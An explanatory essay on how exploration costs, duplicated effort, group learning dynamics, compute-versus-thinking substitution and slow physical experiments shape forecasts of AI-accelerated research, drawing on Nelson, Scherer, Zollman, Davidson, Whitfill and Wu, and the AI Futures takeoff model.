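| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

With 1,023 computers she finishes ten times sooner but runs about a hundred times as many tests.

Parallel testing wastes far fewer tests when one result doesn't help in choosing the next test. If one drug candidate in 200 works and nobody can tell which, a laboratory that tests them one at a time needs 200 rounds on average. A laboratory that tests 20 at once needs between ten and eleven. It finishes 19 times sooner with 5% more tests, because the only wasted tests are in the last batch. Adding researchers or AI copies therefore helps most when there is little to gain from choosing tests cleverly. BASF's search for an ammonia catalyst was closer to this kind of search.

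### When several attempts pay

Making several attempts at once can sometimes save money as well as time. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) retells an example that the economist Richard Nelson published in 1961, in which an air force wants a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of being a good design. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months, while finishing a poor one costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months.

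| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 50.8 months |
| Three prototypes at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

The second prototype helps if the first design is poor and the second is good, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. In that case it saves $50 million, so it saves $12 million on average, which is more than its $10 million cost.

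Scherer points out that Nelson left out the strategy in the last row, where the air force builds another prototype only if the previous one was poor. This strategy is the cheapest but also the slowest, so it is the best choice when a month's delay costs less than about $510,000. Nelson assumed a cost of $1 million a month, which makes building three prototypes at once the best choice.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the desired advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. The US atomic bomb programme met at least the first two conditions. In May 1942 it was supporting five ways of producing the bomb's material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five methods changed several times between 1940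 and 1943. The centrifuge, one of the favourites in December 1941, proved too difficult, and the government cancelled its plant within a year.

A planner can also combine the two strategies. In another of Scherer's examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and the planner wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest schedule starts 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17, and stops at the first success. By our calculation, this takes about 23 projects and three periods on average. Running up to 60 projects one at a time would take an average of 19 projects and 19 periods, so the mixed schedule saves about 16 periods but uses about four more projects. Running all 60 at once would save another two periods but require about 37 more projects than the mixed schedule.

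### Duplicated effort

People who work in parallel may also repeat each other's work. If 100 researchers each pick one of 100 equally promising ideas at random, without knowing what the others chose, they try 63 different ideas on average. With 200 researchers the average is 87, so doubling the number of researchers increases the number of ideas tried by only 37%.

Economists often represent this by assuming that research output is proportional to

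N^λ,

where N is the number of researchers and λ is an exponent below one. In the example, going from 100 to 200 researchers corresponds to a λ of 0.45. Going from 10 to 20 corresponds to 0.93, because ten people rarely collide. The exponent in a real field also reflects other things, such as a shortage of talented people to hire.

It can be useful for more than one researcher to try the same idea. If each has a 30% chance of getting a good idea to work, two independent attempts have a 51% chance of at least one success. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* accepts that uncertainty justifies some duplication but argues that competing companies may do too much. For example, suppose a discovery is worth $10 million, each attempt costs $3 million and has a 50% chance of success, and two successful companies would split the reward. A second company raises the chance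 of a discovery from 50% to 75%, which is worth $2.5 million, less than the attempt costs. But the company still has a reason to enter, because it can expect to earn $3.75 million, partly at the first company's expense.

A company that runs 100 copies of an AI system could give each copy a different idea to explore and avoid accidental duplication. It also doesn't have to hire less talented researchers as it expands. Its exponent could therefore be closer to one than a human field's, as long as it doesn't run out of good ideas. Rival companies that keep their results secret would still duplicate each other's work.

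### Harder ideas and longer training

Even without duplication, a field may need more and more researchers as it uses up the easier ideas. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with progress in various industries, products and companies. Doubling the density of computer chips at the usual rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so progress per researcher in that field has halved roughly every ten years. They found progress per researcher falling, at different rates, everywhere they looked.

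Duplication could explain part of this decline. If λ were 0.5, 18 times as many researchers would supply only about 4.2 times as much effective effort, so ideas would have become only about 4.2 times harder to find. The two explanations are hard to separate using only total effort and total progress. The decline also depends on measuring progress in percentages. Each doubling adds more transistors to a chip than all the earlier doublings combined, so the number of transistors added per researcher has risen enormously.

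Researchers also need longer to learn what others have found, which the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 paper, he reported that inventors in the United States were getting their first patent at an older age, specialising more, and working in teams more often. In fields with more to learn, inventors specialised more and worked in larger teams, but got their first patent at about the same age as inventors in other fields. Specialists need colleagues to cover what they don't know, which makes research harder to organise.

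The burden is much lighter for AI systems because a developer trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies. One copy can also cover many specialities. But every copy starts with the same gaps in knowledge and must still learn results that appeared after training.

### Groups that settle too early

Groups may also explore too little. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) explains that familiar methods bring quick and fairly certain returns, while exploration brings late and uncertain ones that may benefit somebody else. People also get better at what they practise, so a new method looks worse even if it has more potential.

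March uses a simulation to illustrate how a group loses its variety. Fifty people start with random beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts, and their organisation has an official view of those facts, which is blank at first. In each round, people adopt the official view on some of the points where they disagree with it, and the organisation revises its view towards the majority opinion of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than the official view. Eventually everyone holds the same beliefs, some of which may be false.

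The organisation ends up with the most knowledge when it revises its view quickly and its members adopt that view slowly. It can't learn from people who already agree with it, so fast learners soon have nothing to contribute. A mix of fast and slow learners does better than a group in which everybody learns at the average speed of that mix. But the slow learners contribute more than their share of the improvement and the fast learners get more than their share of the benefit, so nobody has a personal reason to learn slowly.

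*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists who run experiments, unlike the people in March's simulation. The scientists repeatedly use whichever method currently looks better and learn from their own results and those of some colleagues. In some cases, the community was more likely to settle on the better method when its members saw fewer of each other's results, though it took longer.

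A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an old method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows the new one's success rate. Ten laboratories each try the new method five times and drop it if it works less than half the time. If they keep their results to themselves, each has a 32% chance of wrongly dropping it, but the chance that all ten do so is about one in 100,000. If they pool their 50 results and decide together, the chance of wrongly dropping it falls to 6%, but if that happens, all ten stop testing it and nobody is left to discover the mistake.

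Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, uses stomach ulcer research as a real example of scientists abandoning a correct theory. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, and most researchers dropped the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize. Zollman's simulations suggest that limiting the information scientists share, or having scientists with very strong opinions, can keep researchers working on such a theory. With both at once, the community may never agree.

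David Lazer and Allan Friedman reached a similar conclusion in 2007 with a simulation of people who copy better solutions from their contacts and otherwise try small changes of their own. Groups that communicated quickly found better solutions at first than groups that communicated slowly, but worse ones in the end.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) repeated Zollman's simulations with other values and found that sharing less helps mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, the experiments are small and the methods differ little. Likewise, in our example, if 100 laboratories pool their results instead of ten, the chance that they wrongly drop the new method falls from 6% to a few in a million.

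Experiments with people also give mixed results. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had groups of 16 people solve a complex problem online, and the groups with faster communication did better, contrary to Lazer and Friedman's simulation. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which people who always saw each other's answers explored too little and found the best solutions less often, though their average answer was better. People who saw the answers only every third round explored enough on their own and could still copy a good solution.

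What people share also matters. Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015), in *Facts and Figuring*, studied groups of 16 people who had to gather clues and propose theories. People in tightly connected groups gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories. This suggests that groups should share data quickly and conclusions more slowly.

### Copies that think alike

Copies of an AI system can share every observation at once, and they can run so many experiments that an unlucky result should rarely mislead them all. But if they all chose the same unsuitable test, they would all get the same wrong answer, however many experiments they ran. The 1954 ulcer study examined over a thousand patients but missed the bacteria, because it didn't use the stain that later made them easy to see.

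Copies also tend to have similar ideas, which reduces the benefit of having many. If the quality of their ideas has a correlation of ρ, the best of n ideas is on average better than a typical one by

√(1 − ρ) × E(n)

standard deviations, where E(n) is again the expected maximum of n independent draws. For 100 independent researchers this is 2.51. For 100 copies with a correlation of 0.75 it is half as much, or 1.25, about the same as for six independent researchers. A thousand such copies would be worth about twelve. Nobody has measured this correlation for research ideas, and the figure of 0.75 is only an illustration.

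*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether more varied ideas help AI agents. It covers 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning contest tasks in which an agent earns a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. Agents whose first ideas used a wider range of model types earned more medals (correlation 0.57). But the better language models also produced more varied ideas, so the correlation alone doesn't show that variety helped.

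They therefore ran an experiment with one language model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the tasks, changing the normal instructions, which asked for varied ideas, to ask for similar ones. The change raised the share of tasks where the first five ideas included at most two model types from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

About half of this drop came from two tasks, both about rewriting text in a standard form. The agents with the altered instructions kept trying to use the same model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they also tried other approaches. By our calculation, the medal rate on the other 20 tasks fell by only about four to five percentage points. Much of the benefit of variety therefore came from having other ideas to fall back on when the agents could not carry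 one out, and this benefit may shrink as agents become better programmers. The altered instructions also left out a request to move from simple to complex ideas, which may have affected the results.

*FML-bench* (2025) compared several agents on other machine learning problems and also found that, among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the same agent used different language models, how widely it explored mattered less than the models' other abilities, such as reasoning and programming.

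Developers can't easily get more variety by making a model's word choices more random. Audran-Reiss and colleagues tried this and found no effect on the medal rate. Asking for bolder ideas can even reduce variety. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured how much product ideas differed from each other, on a scale where 0 means identical. An agent that repeatedly revised its ideas to make them bolder scored 0.575. When people chose the problem and AI only proposed the solution, the score was 0.739. Giving the AI different personas to imitate and different practical constraints also increased variety. People working without AI had the most varied ideas.

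Studies disagree about whether agents should discuss their ideas. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) found that more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas all led to more varied research ideas. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents that write research proposals together converge too early. The results probably depend on how the discussion works. The agents in the first study had different roles, including critic, whereas agents that mainly read and extend each other's proposals are more likely to end up with the same one.

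A developer can assign some AI copies to unpopular theories and let them see new data but not the other copies' conclusions. This is harder for the manager of a human laboratory, because few people would choose to be the slow learners in March's simulation, and few scientists want to spend years on a theory their colleagues have given up. A team of people and AI systems may provide still more variety if the two tend to make different mistakes, as they did in BrainBench.

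### Whether AI narrows science

Scientists who use the same AI tools might also study the same things. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked for this in 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025. They identified about 311,000 papers that used AI. They then used a language model to place every paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together.

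Random batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers crowd around popular results without building on one another's work. But scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not.

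A gap of 4.63% is small, and part of it may arise because AI papers describe similar methods, which would place them closer together even when their topics differ. The comparison also uses batches of equal size, so science as a whole could still cover more topics if AI lets scientists publish more. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data predate large language models.

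*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers using AI were more novel on average and received more citations, especially when their authors adapted AI closely to their field. These papers could still be more alike, because each can differ from earlier work while resembling the other new ones. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) describes an experiment in which writers with access to AI wrote stories that raters found more creative but that were more like each other.

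Hao and colleagues found that how much scientists used AI on a topic depended heavily on the amount of available data, and little on the topic's popularity or funding. If scientists move to topics with plenty of data because AI works well there, fewer will run the first experiments on topics with almost no data.

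## When experiments rather than thinking limit progress

A company that runs thousands of copies of an AI researcher may have more ideas than it has chips or laboratories to test them with. More thinking then helps only if it reduces the number of experiments each advance needs. The shortage is mostly of computing power in AI research, and more often of calendar time in medicine.

### A formula for replacing experiments with thinking

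Economists often use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution to describe how well one input can replace another. For research, it can be written as

Y = (0.5 K^p + 0.5 L^p)^(1/p),

where K is the amount of experimentation, L is the amount of thinking and Y is the pace of progress, each set to 1 today. Tom Davidson uses it this way in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), with K standing for the computing power available for experiments.

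The number p determines how easily thinking can replace experiments. If p is 1, the two are interchangeable. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = √(KL), so a hundred times the thinking gives ten times the progress. If p is negative, more thinking alone cannot raise progress above a fixed limit. For example, if p is −0.2 and K stays at 1, then as L grows without limit, L^(−0.2) approaches zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. With 900 times the thinking, L^(−0.2) is 0.257, and Y is (0.5 + 0.128)^(−5), or about 10.

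Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution itself, which is σ = 1/(1 − p). It is below 1 when p is negative.

| p | σ | Progress with 10 times the thinking | With 900 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 30 | No limit |

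Most of these values of p give similar results with ten times the thinking. The results differ widely at 900 times, and nobody has observed research under those conditions.

Research taste has the same effect as K in this formula, because getting twice as much from each experiment is equivalent to running twice as many. When p is −0.2, the ceiling is 32 × K, so doubling taste raises it from 32 to 64. If the whole staff went from median taste to the 99.9th percentile, which AI Futures guess is 3.7 times as good, the ceiling would rise to 118. Taste also becomes more valuable as the amount of thinking grows. Doubling taste today would speed up progress by 40%, but with 900 times as much thinking, it would raise the pace from about 10 to about 18 times today's.

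The result therefore depends on how a forecaster models greater intelligence. If a smarter system only adds to L, the ceiling still limits progress. If it also chooses better experiments and learns more from each one, it raises the ceiling, at least until its experiments are as informative as they can be.

### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's ratio of research compute to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If the ratio rises by 2% when the price of chips relative to wages falls by 1%, σ is 2.

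The resulting estimate was 2.58, which means thinking can easily replace compute. With that value, the formula implies that 900 times as much thinking would make progress about 300 times faster.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ a second way, replacing research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They did this because companies train larger models every year, and an experiment that was informative for a small model may not be informative for a large one. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

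An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can give both answers. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company buys six times as much of it per employee, and its largest model needs ten times as much as before. Measured in compute, the price halved and the quantity rose sixfold, so σ is log 6 / log 2 = 2.58. Measured in near-frontier experiments, the price rose fivefold and the quantity per employee fell to 0.6 times its earlier level, so σ is about 0.32. Either way, the company spends three times as much on compute per dollar of wages. Under the first measure, spending rose because the company bought much more compute when it got cheaper. Under the second, it rose because experiments got more expensive and the company couldn't do without them.

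Whitfill and Wu see arguments for both versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate.

The data have serious weaknesses. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI's spending in 2024. In the second version, this assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year, so the estimate only reflects how staff numbers changed.

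The ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimated that final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would leave far more for experiments, though the two sources may define training differently. Whitfill and Wu's figures also imply that OpenAI's research computing cost around $30 million, when the company reportedly spent about $1 billion. These errors would not affect the estimates if they stayed proportionally the same every year, but nobody knows whether they did.

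Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They suggest that AI companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would probably be of little use for estimating p. In the formula, doubling only the thinking raises progress by 33% if p is −1 and by 41% if p is 0, and few managers could tell those apart. An experiment would have to change the amount of thinking by much more than a factor of two.

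### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much thinking in total. The copies were no smarter than the people they replaced, and the company's computing power kept growing at its usual rate.

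| Researcher | Overall speed-up of AI progress | Effect of better-designed experiments | Effect of using smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | Less than 2 times | More than 1.5 times |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 10% to 15% | 15% to 20% |

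The last two columns apply only to the experimental part of a project. Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. They disagreed far more about how much the experiments could shrink. One thought that people already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments are worth vastly more than the rest, so a company that could pick more of those would gain a great deal.

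In the formula, a 2-fold speed-up corresponds to a p of −1 and a 20-fold speed-up to about −0.07, so the answers cover almost the whole range in dispute. The comparison is only rough because K was growing in the scenario. The interviews also took place in March 2024, before AI agents could do much research. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own contacts and believe the group best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

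### Whether AI companies can get around the shortage

The debate about p matters because some researchers expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. Researchers at Epoch AI objected that a shortage of experiments could soon stop it. They had no estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a p of roughly −0.4 and a ceiling of 5.7.

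Davidson thinks this comparison makes the bottleneck look too strong. Economists' estimates of p range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that if all of a company's researchers were as good as its top employee, it would progress six times as fast as if they were all as good as its median one. A real company already employs its best people, so its gain would be smaller. The guess therefore doesn't by itself contradict a ceiling of 5.7, though it does suggest that the quality of researchers matters a great deal.

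He also expects AI researchers to find ways around the shortage, mainly by running smaller experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides some support. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated how much computing the original research took. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computing than training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could not change the trained model.

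These figures exclude failed experiments and most later large-scale tests. The computing used for the more demanding innovations has also risen by a factor of 2.5 a year. Barnett thinks researchers could have managed with less computing, since they had little reason to limit how much they used.

The main difficulty with small experiments is that they can mislead researchers about what works at larger scale. One interviewed researcher gave the example of training models on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 but might not have improved GPT-2. A company that had tested the method only on GPT-2 might have dropped it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations whose benefit grows with scale: the Transformer, which is the design behind today's language models, and a better balance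 between model size and the amount of training text.

Such innovations could still be found with little compute. The Transformer's inventors trained all their models on a single machine with eight chips, according to Barnett. But a small experiment can't easily show how large the benefit will become at larger scales. A company with many promising small results would still need larger runs to choose among them, unless its researchers learned to extrapolate better.

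AI researchers could also design experiments better, watch them constantly and stop the unpromising ones early. TasteVal has measured such savings in chip time, though only on small problems with a clear score. These savings count as an increase in K in the formula.

Davidson argues that K would grow even without new chips. Companies need compute to run experiments, and when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A software explosion would then increase both inputs, and the ceiling would keep rising.

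One reply is that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. If a company uses better algorithms to train more capable models at the same cost, it can run no more of these near-frontier experiments than before. Davidson answers that the company could keep its best model the same size for a while and use the efficiency gains to run more experiments. He adds that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, reducing the number of possible near-frontier experiments. But companies also hired many more researchers over that period, which may have made up for some of the loss.

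History is also evidence against a strongly negative p if K means compute. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew perhaps 100-million-fold, and human research effort perhaps a thousandfold. If the two had been equally limiting in 2012 and p were −0.4, then by 2025 a 1% increase in compute would have sped up progress by only about 0.01%. Companies would have had little reason to keep spending so heavily on chips. This argument is much weaker if K means near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

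Davidson notes that economists find weaker bottlenecks over longer periods, probably because companies reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful. He suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, because the systems would have to test which new way of working was better, and some of those tests would take as long as the experiments themselves.

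Weighing all this, he thinks p is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies could, despite the bottleneck, improve their software by a factor of at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware. The measure is effective training compute, meaning the computing that older software would have needed to train an equally good model. Estimates of how fast such an explosion would actually run also depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

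Davidson expects AI systems to gather more experience of a field in under a year than a human expert does in a lifetime, because every copy can learn from what all the others see. If an advance takes 1,000 experiments, a person might see ten of them and an AI system all 1,000. Sourbut replied that people in the same laboratory also learn from one another's experiments, though less completely. Somebody still has to run the 1,000 experiments, and in chemistry no amount of computation on AI chips can replace them.

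Davidson and Sourbut largely agree about how research works but disagree about the quantities. One worry about research taste is that running more experiments also makes existing taste outdated sooner. Davidson's point answers this worry, because a system that sees all of a field's experiments instead of 1% of them gains experience without making the field advance any faster. This helps only in fields where the experiments are run, and Sourbut is less sure than Davidson how soon laboratories outside computing could supply enough of them.

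### Experiments that take physical time

A company can buy more chips, but it can't buy a faster-growing mouse. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei borrows from economics the idea of the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more of it helps when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can limit those returns:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow, machines move and people reply
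- missing data, as in particle physics
- complexity, because some systems are chaotic and nobody can predict them far ahead
- constraints from people, including laws, habits and their willingness to take part in trials
- the laws of physics, which no intelligence can break

He considers only the last of these permanent and expects AI to find ways around the others over time. On that basis, he thinks AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. One researcher in the Forethought interviews similarly said that the best use of abundant thinking might be to design laboratories that produce physical results much faster.

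Drug development shows how long experiments can take. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes typical lengths for clinical trials, and the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade association, has calculated how long drugs spent in each stage between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Typical length given by the FDA | Average time in the stage according to BIO |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Several months | 2.3 years |
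| Phase II | Several months to 2 years | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 1 to 4 years | 3.3 years |
| Review by the regulator | 6 to 10 months | 1.3 years |

The stages add up to 10.5 years. If finding a candidate takes another four years, a system that found one instantly would cut the total from 14.5 years to 10.5, or by 28%. The system could also find many candidates at once, so patients might get more new drugs each year, but each drug would still spend a decade in testing.

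Biological processes account for only part of that decade. A Phase I study takes several months, but the whole phase takes more than two years. Companies spend the rest of the time recruiting volunteers, negotiating with hospitals, analysing results, raising money and planning the next trial, and they often run more than one trial in a phase. Better organisation could shorten much of this, with or without AI.

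The biological part depends on the disease. Suppose a company tests a drug to prevent heart attacks, and 300 heart attacks must occur during the trial to compare the treated and untreated groups reliably. If 5% of patients have one each year, a trial with 3,000 patients takes two years and one with 6,000 takes a year. Enrolling more patients can therefore shorten the trial, as long as the drug works soon after people start taking it. If the drug takes five years to have any effect, the trial must last at least five years, however many patients enroll.

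Sometimes researchers can measure an earlier sign instead. HIV researchers can judge a drug within months by the amount of virus in a patient's blood, without waiting for the patient to fall ill. But they first needed long studies to establish that this measurement predicts illness.

The first COVID-19 vaccines show how quickly trials can go. Moderna and its government partners settled on the design of their vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after scientists in China published the virus's genome. The FDA authorised it for emergency use on 18 December. The rest of the work therefore took eleven months after a two-day design stage, although the design relied on years of earlier experiments with related viruses.

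Biology required at least about six weeks of those eleven months, because volunteers received two doses four weeks apart and then needed time to develop immunity. The company also had to wait for enough of the 30,000 volunteers in its last trial to catch the disease naturally. Researchers could have shortened that wait by infecting volunteers deliberately, so ethics as well as biology determined its length. Most of the time saved compared with an ordinary vaccine came from institutional changes. Companies overlapped the trial phases, governments paid for factories before the results were in, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived.

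Amodei uses this example to argue that trials are slow largely because most drugs have small or unclear effects, and that a drug with a large effect gets through much faster. Statistics support him, since a trial needs only a quarter as many patients to distinguish an effect from noise when the effect is twice as large. But the COVID-19 trials also benefited from a common disease, an outcome that appeared within weeks, and nearly unlimited money. A very good drug for a slow, rare disease would have none of these advantages.

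The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect such limits to matter more than Amodei does. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and people and organisations adopting those products, each of which happens at its own speed. Much of the knowledge needed for a product is not written down, and developers can get it only by using the product in real conditions. Where mistakes are dangerous, they have to start on a small scale. Developers of self-driving cars had to gain experience on public roads over many years, because nobody would let them test unproven cars over a billion miles at once.

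Both sides accept that real-world tests are slow, but they disagree about whether AI can speed them up. Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on past technologies, which could not help redesign their own tests, so the comparison may understate AI's speed. Amodei relies on methods that nobody has invented yet and that will also need testing.

### Learning by making things

Wright's law provides evidence that doing, and not only thinking, makes technology cheaper. Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, reported in 1936 that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by about 20% each time the total number built doubled. In general, the cost of the Nth unit is

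C(N) = C(1) × N^(−b),

where b is 0.32 for a fall of 20% per doubling. After ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many units, the cost is 89% lower. The price of solar panels has followed a similar curve since the 1970s and has fallen by more than 99%.

Engineers and workers learn from making things because every unit is also a small experiment. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a steelworks at Horndal in Sweden where output per hour of work rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without significant new investment. Workers had presumably found many small improvements that no one had planned.

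However, the law is a correlation, and cause could run the other way, since falling costs lead people to buy more. Costs might also fall simply because science advances with time. François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer tried to separate these effects using data on American military production during the Second World War, when the government ordered huge quantities of goods because it needed them, not because they had become cheap. They attributed roughly half of the fall in costs to production experience and half to the passage of time.

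A manufacturer that learns more from each unit might need to build fewer of them to cut its costs. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of total output, the manufacturer has to raise total output to 8.6 times its current level to halve them. If a better learner could cut costs 30% with each doubling, 3.8 times would be enough. It would still have to build those units, and the time that takes depends on factories, materials and customers.

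## What exploration costs imply for forecasts of AI progress

Two recent models address whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress speed up by itself, but only one includes research taste. Taste affects the answer mainly by reducing the number of experiments each advance needs, which also saves calendar time when the supply of chips is fixed.

### Taste in the AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Model, which divides the automation of AI research into three stages. First, AI systems take over a company's coding. Then their research taste rises to the level of the best human researcher, and finally they improve themselves without human help. The last stage may lead to superintelligence, which the developers define as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed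 the median professional.

At every stage of the model, research effort equals research taste multiplied by experiment throughput. Throughput depends on coding and experiment compute, combined using a substitution formula whose parameter p has a median of about −0.155. When compute is scarce, faster coding therefore helps less and less, while better taste still raises research effort in proportion.

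Research effort improves software according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × taste × throughput.

Here S is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of each unit of training compute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. More efficient software also trains AI systems with better taste. If taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute, and the company gets no new chips, taste is proportional to S^m. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

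S^(m − β).

If m is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even if coding and the supply of chips stay the same. AI Futures calls this a taste-only singularity, although its model includes limits that eventually slow the acceleration.

Eli Lifland, one of the developers, has median estimates of 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With these values, a 16-fold increase in software efficiency doubles taste, but ideas also become harder to find, so the same percentage improvement takes 2.4 times as much research effort. Doubled taste doesn't fully offset this, so the next doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the last.

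Lifland's median case therefore does not include a taste-only singularity, but he is very uncertain about the parameters. In 38% of his simulations, each doubling is faster than the one before. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Even without a taste-only singularity, progress can be fast because companies keep buying chips. In half of his simulations, superintelligence arrives within about five years of fully automated coding.

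### What the developers doubt

Whether taste alone can speed up progress depends on three things: how much more a top researcher gets from each experiment than a median one, how quickly AI taste improves with effective compute, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. The estimate of the first draws on the survey of twelve people. The estimate of the second draws on how fast AI systems had passed through the human range on other measures, since nobody had yet measured taste directly.

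Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, trusts the model's forecast of when automation will arrive more than its forecast of what happens afterward. He also wants to think more about experiments that have to run one after another. In the model, the bottleneck is a shortage of chips, but a company with plenty of chips may still have to wait for long experiments to finish.

Lifland thinks the model leaves out some things that would speed up the last stage. A company with abundant AI labour could move to research that needs fewer experiments, and AI could also help design and make chips. Largely for these reasons, he uses his own judgement to raise the estimated chance of superintelligence within three years of automated coding from the model's 43% to 60%.

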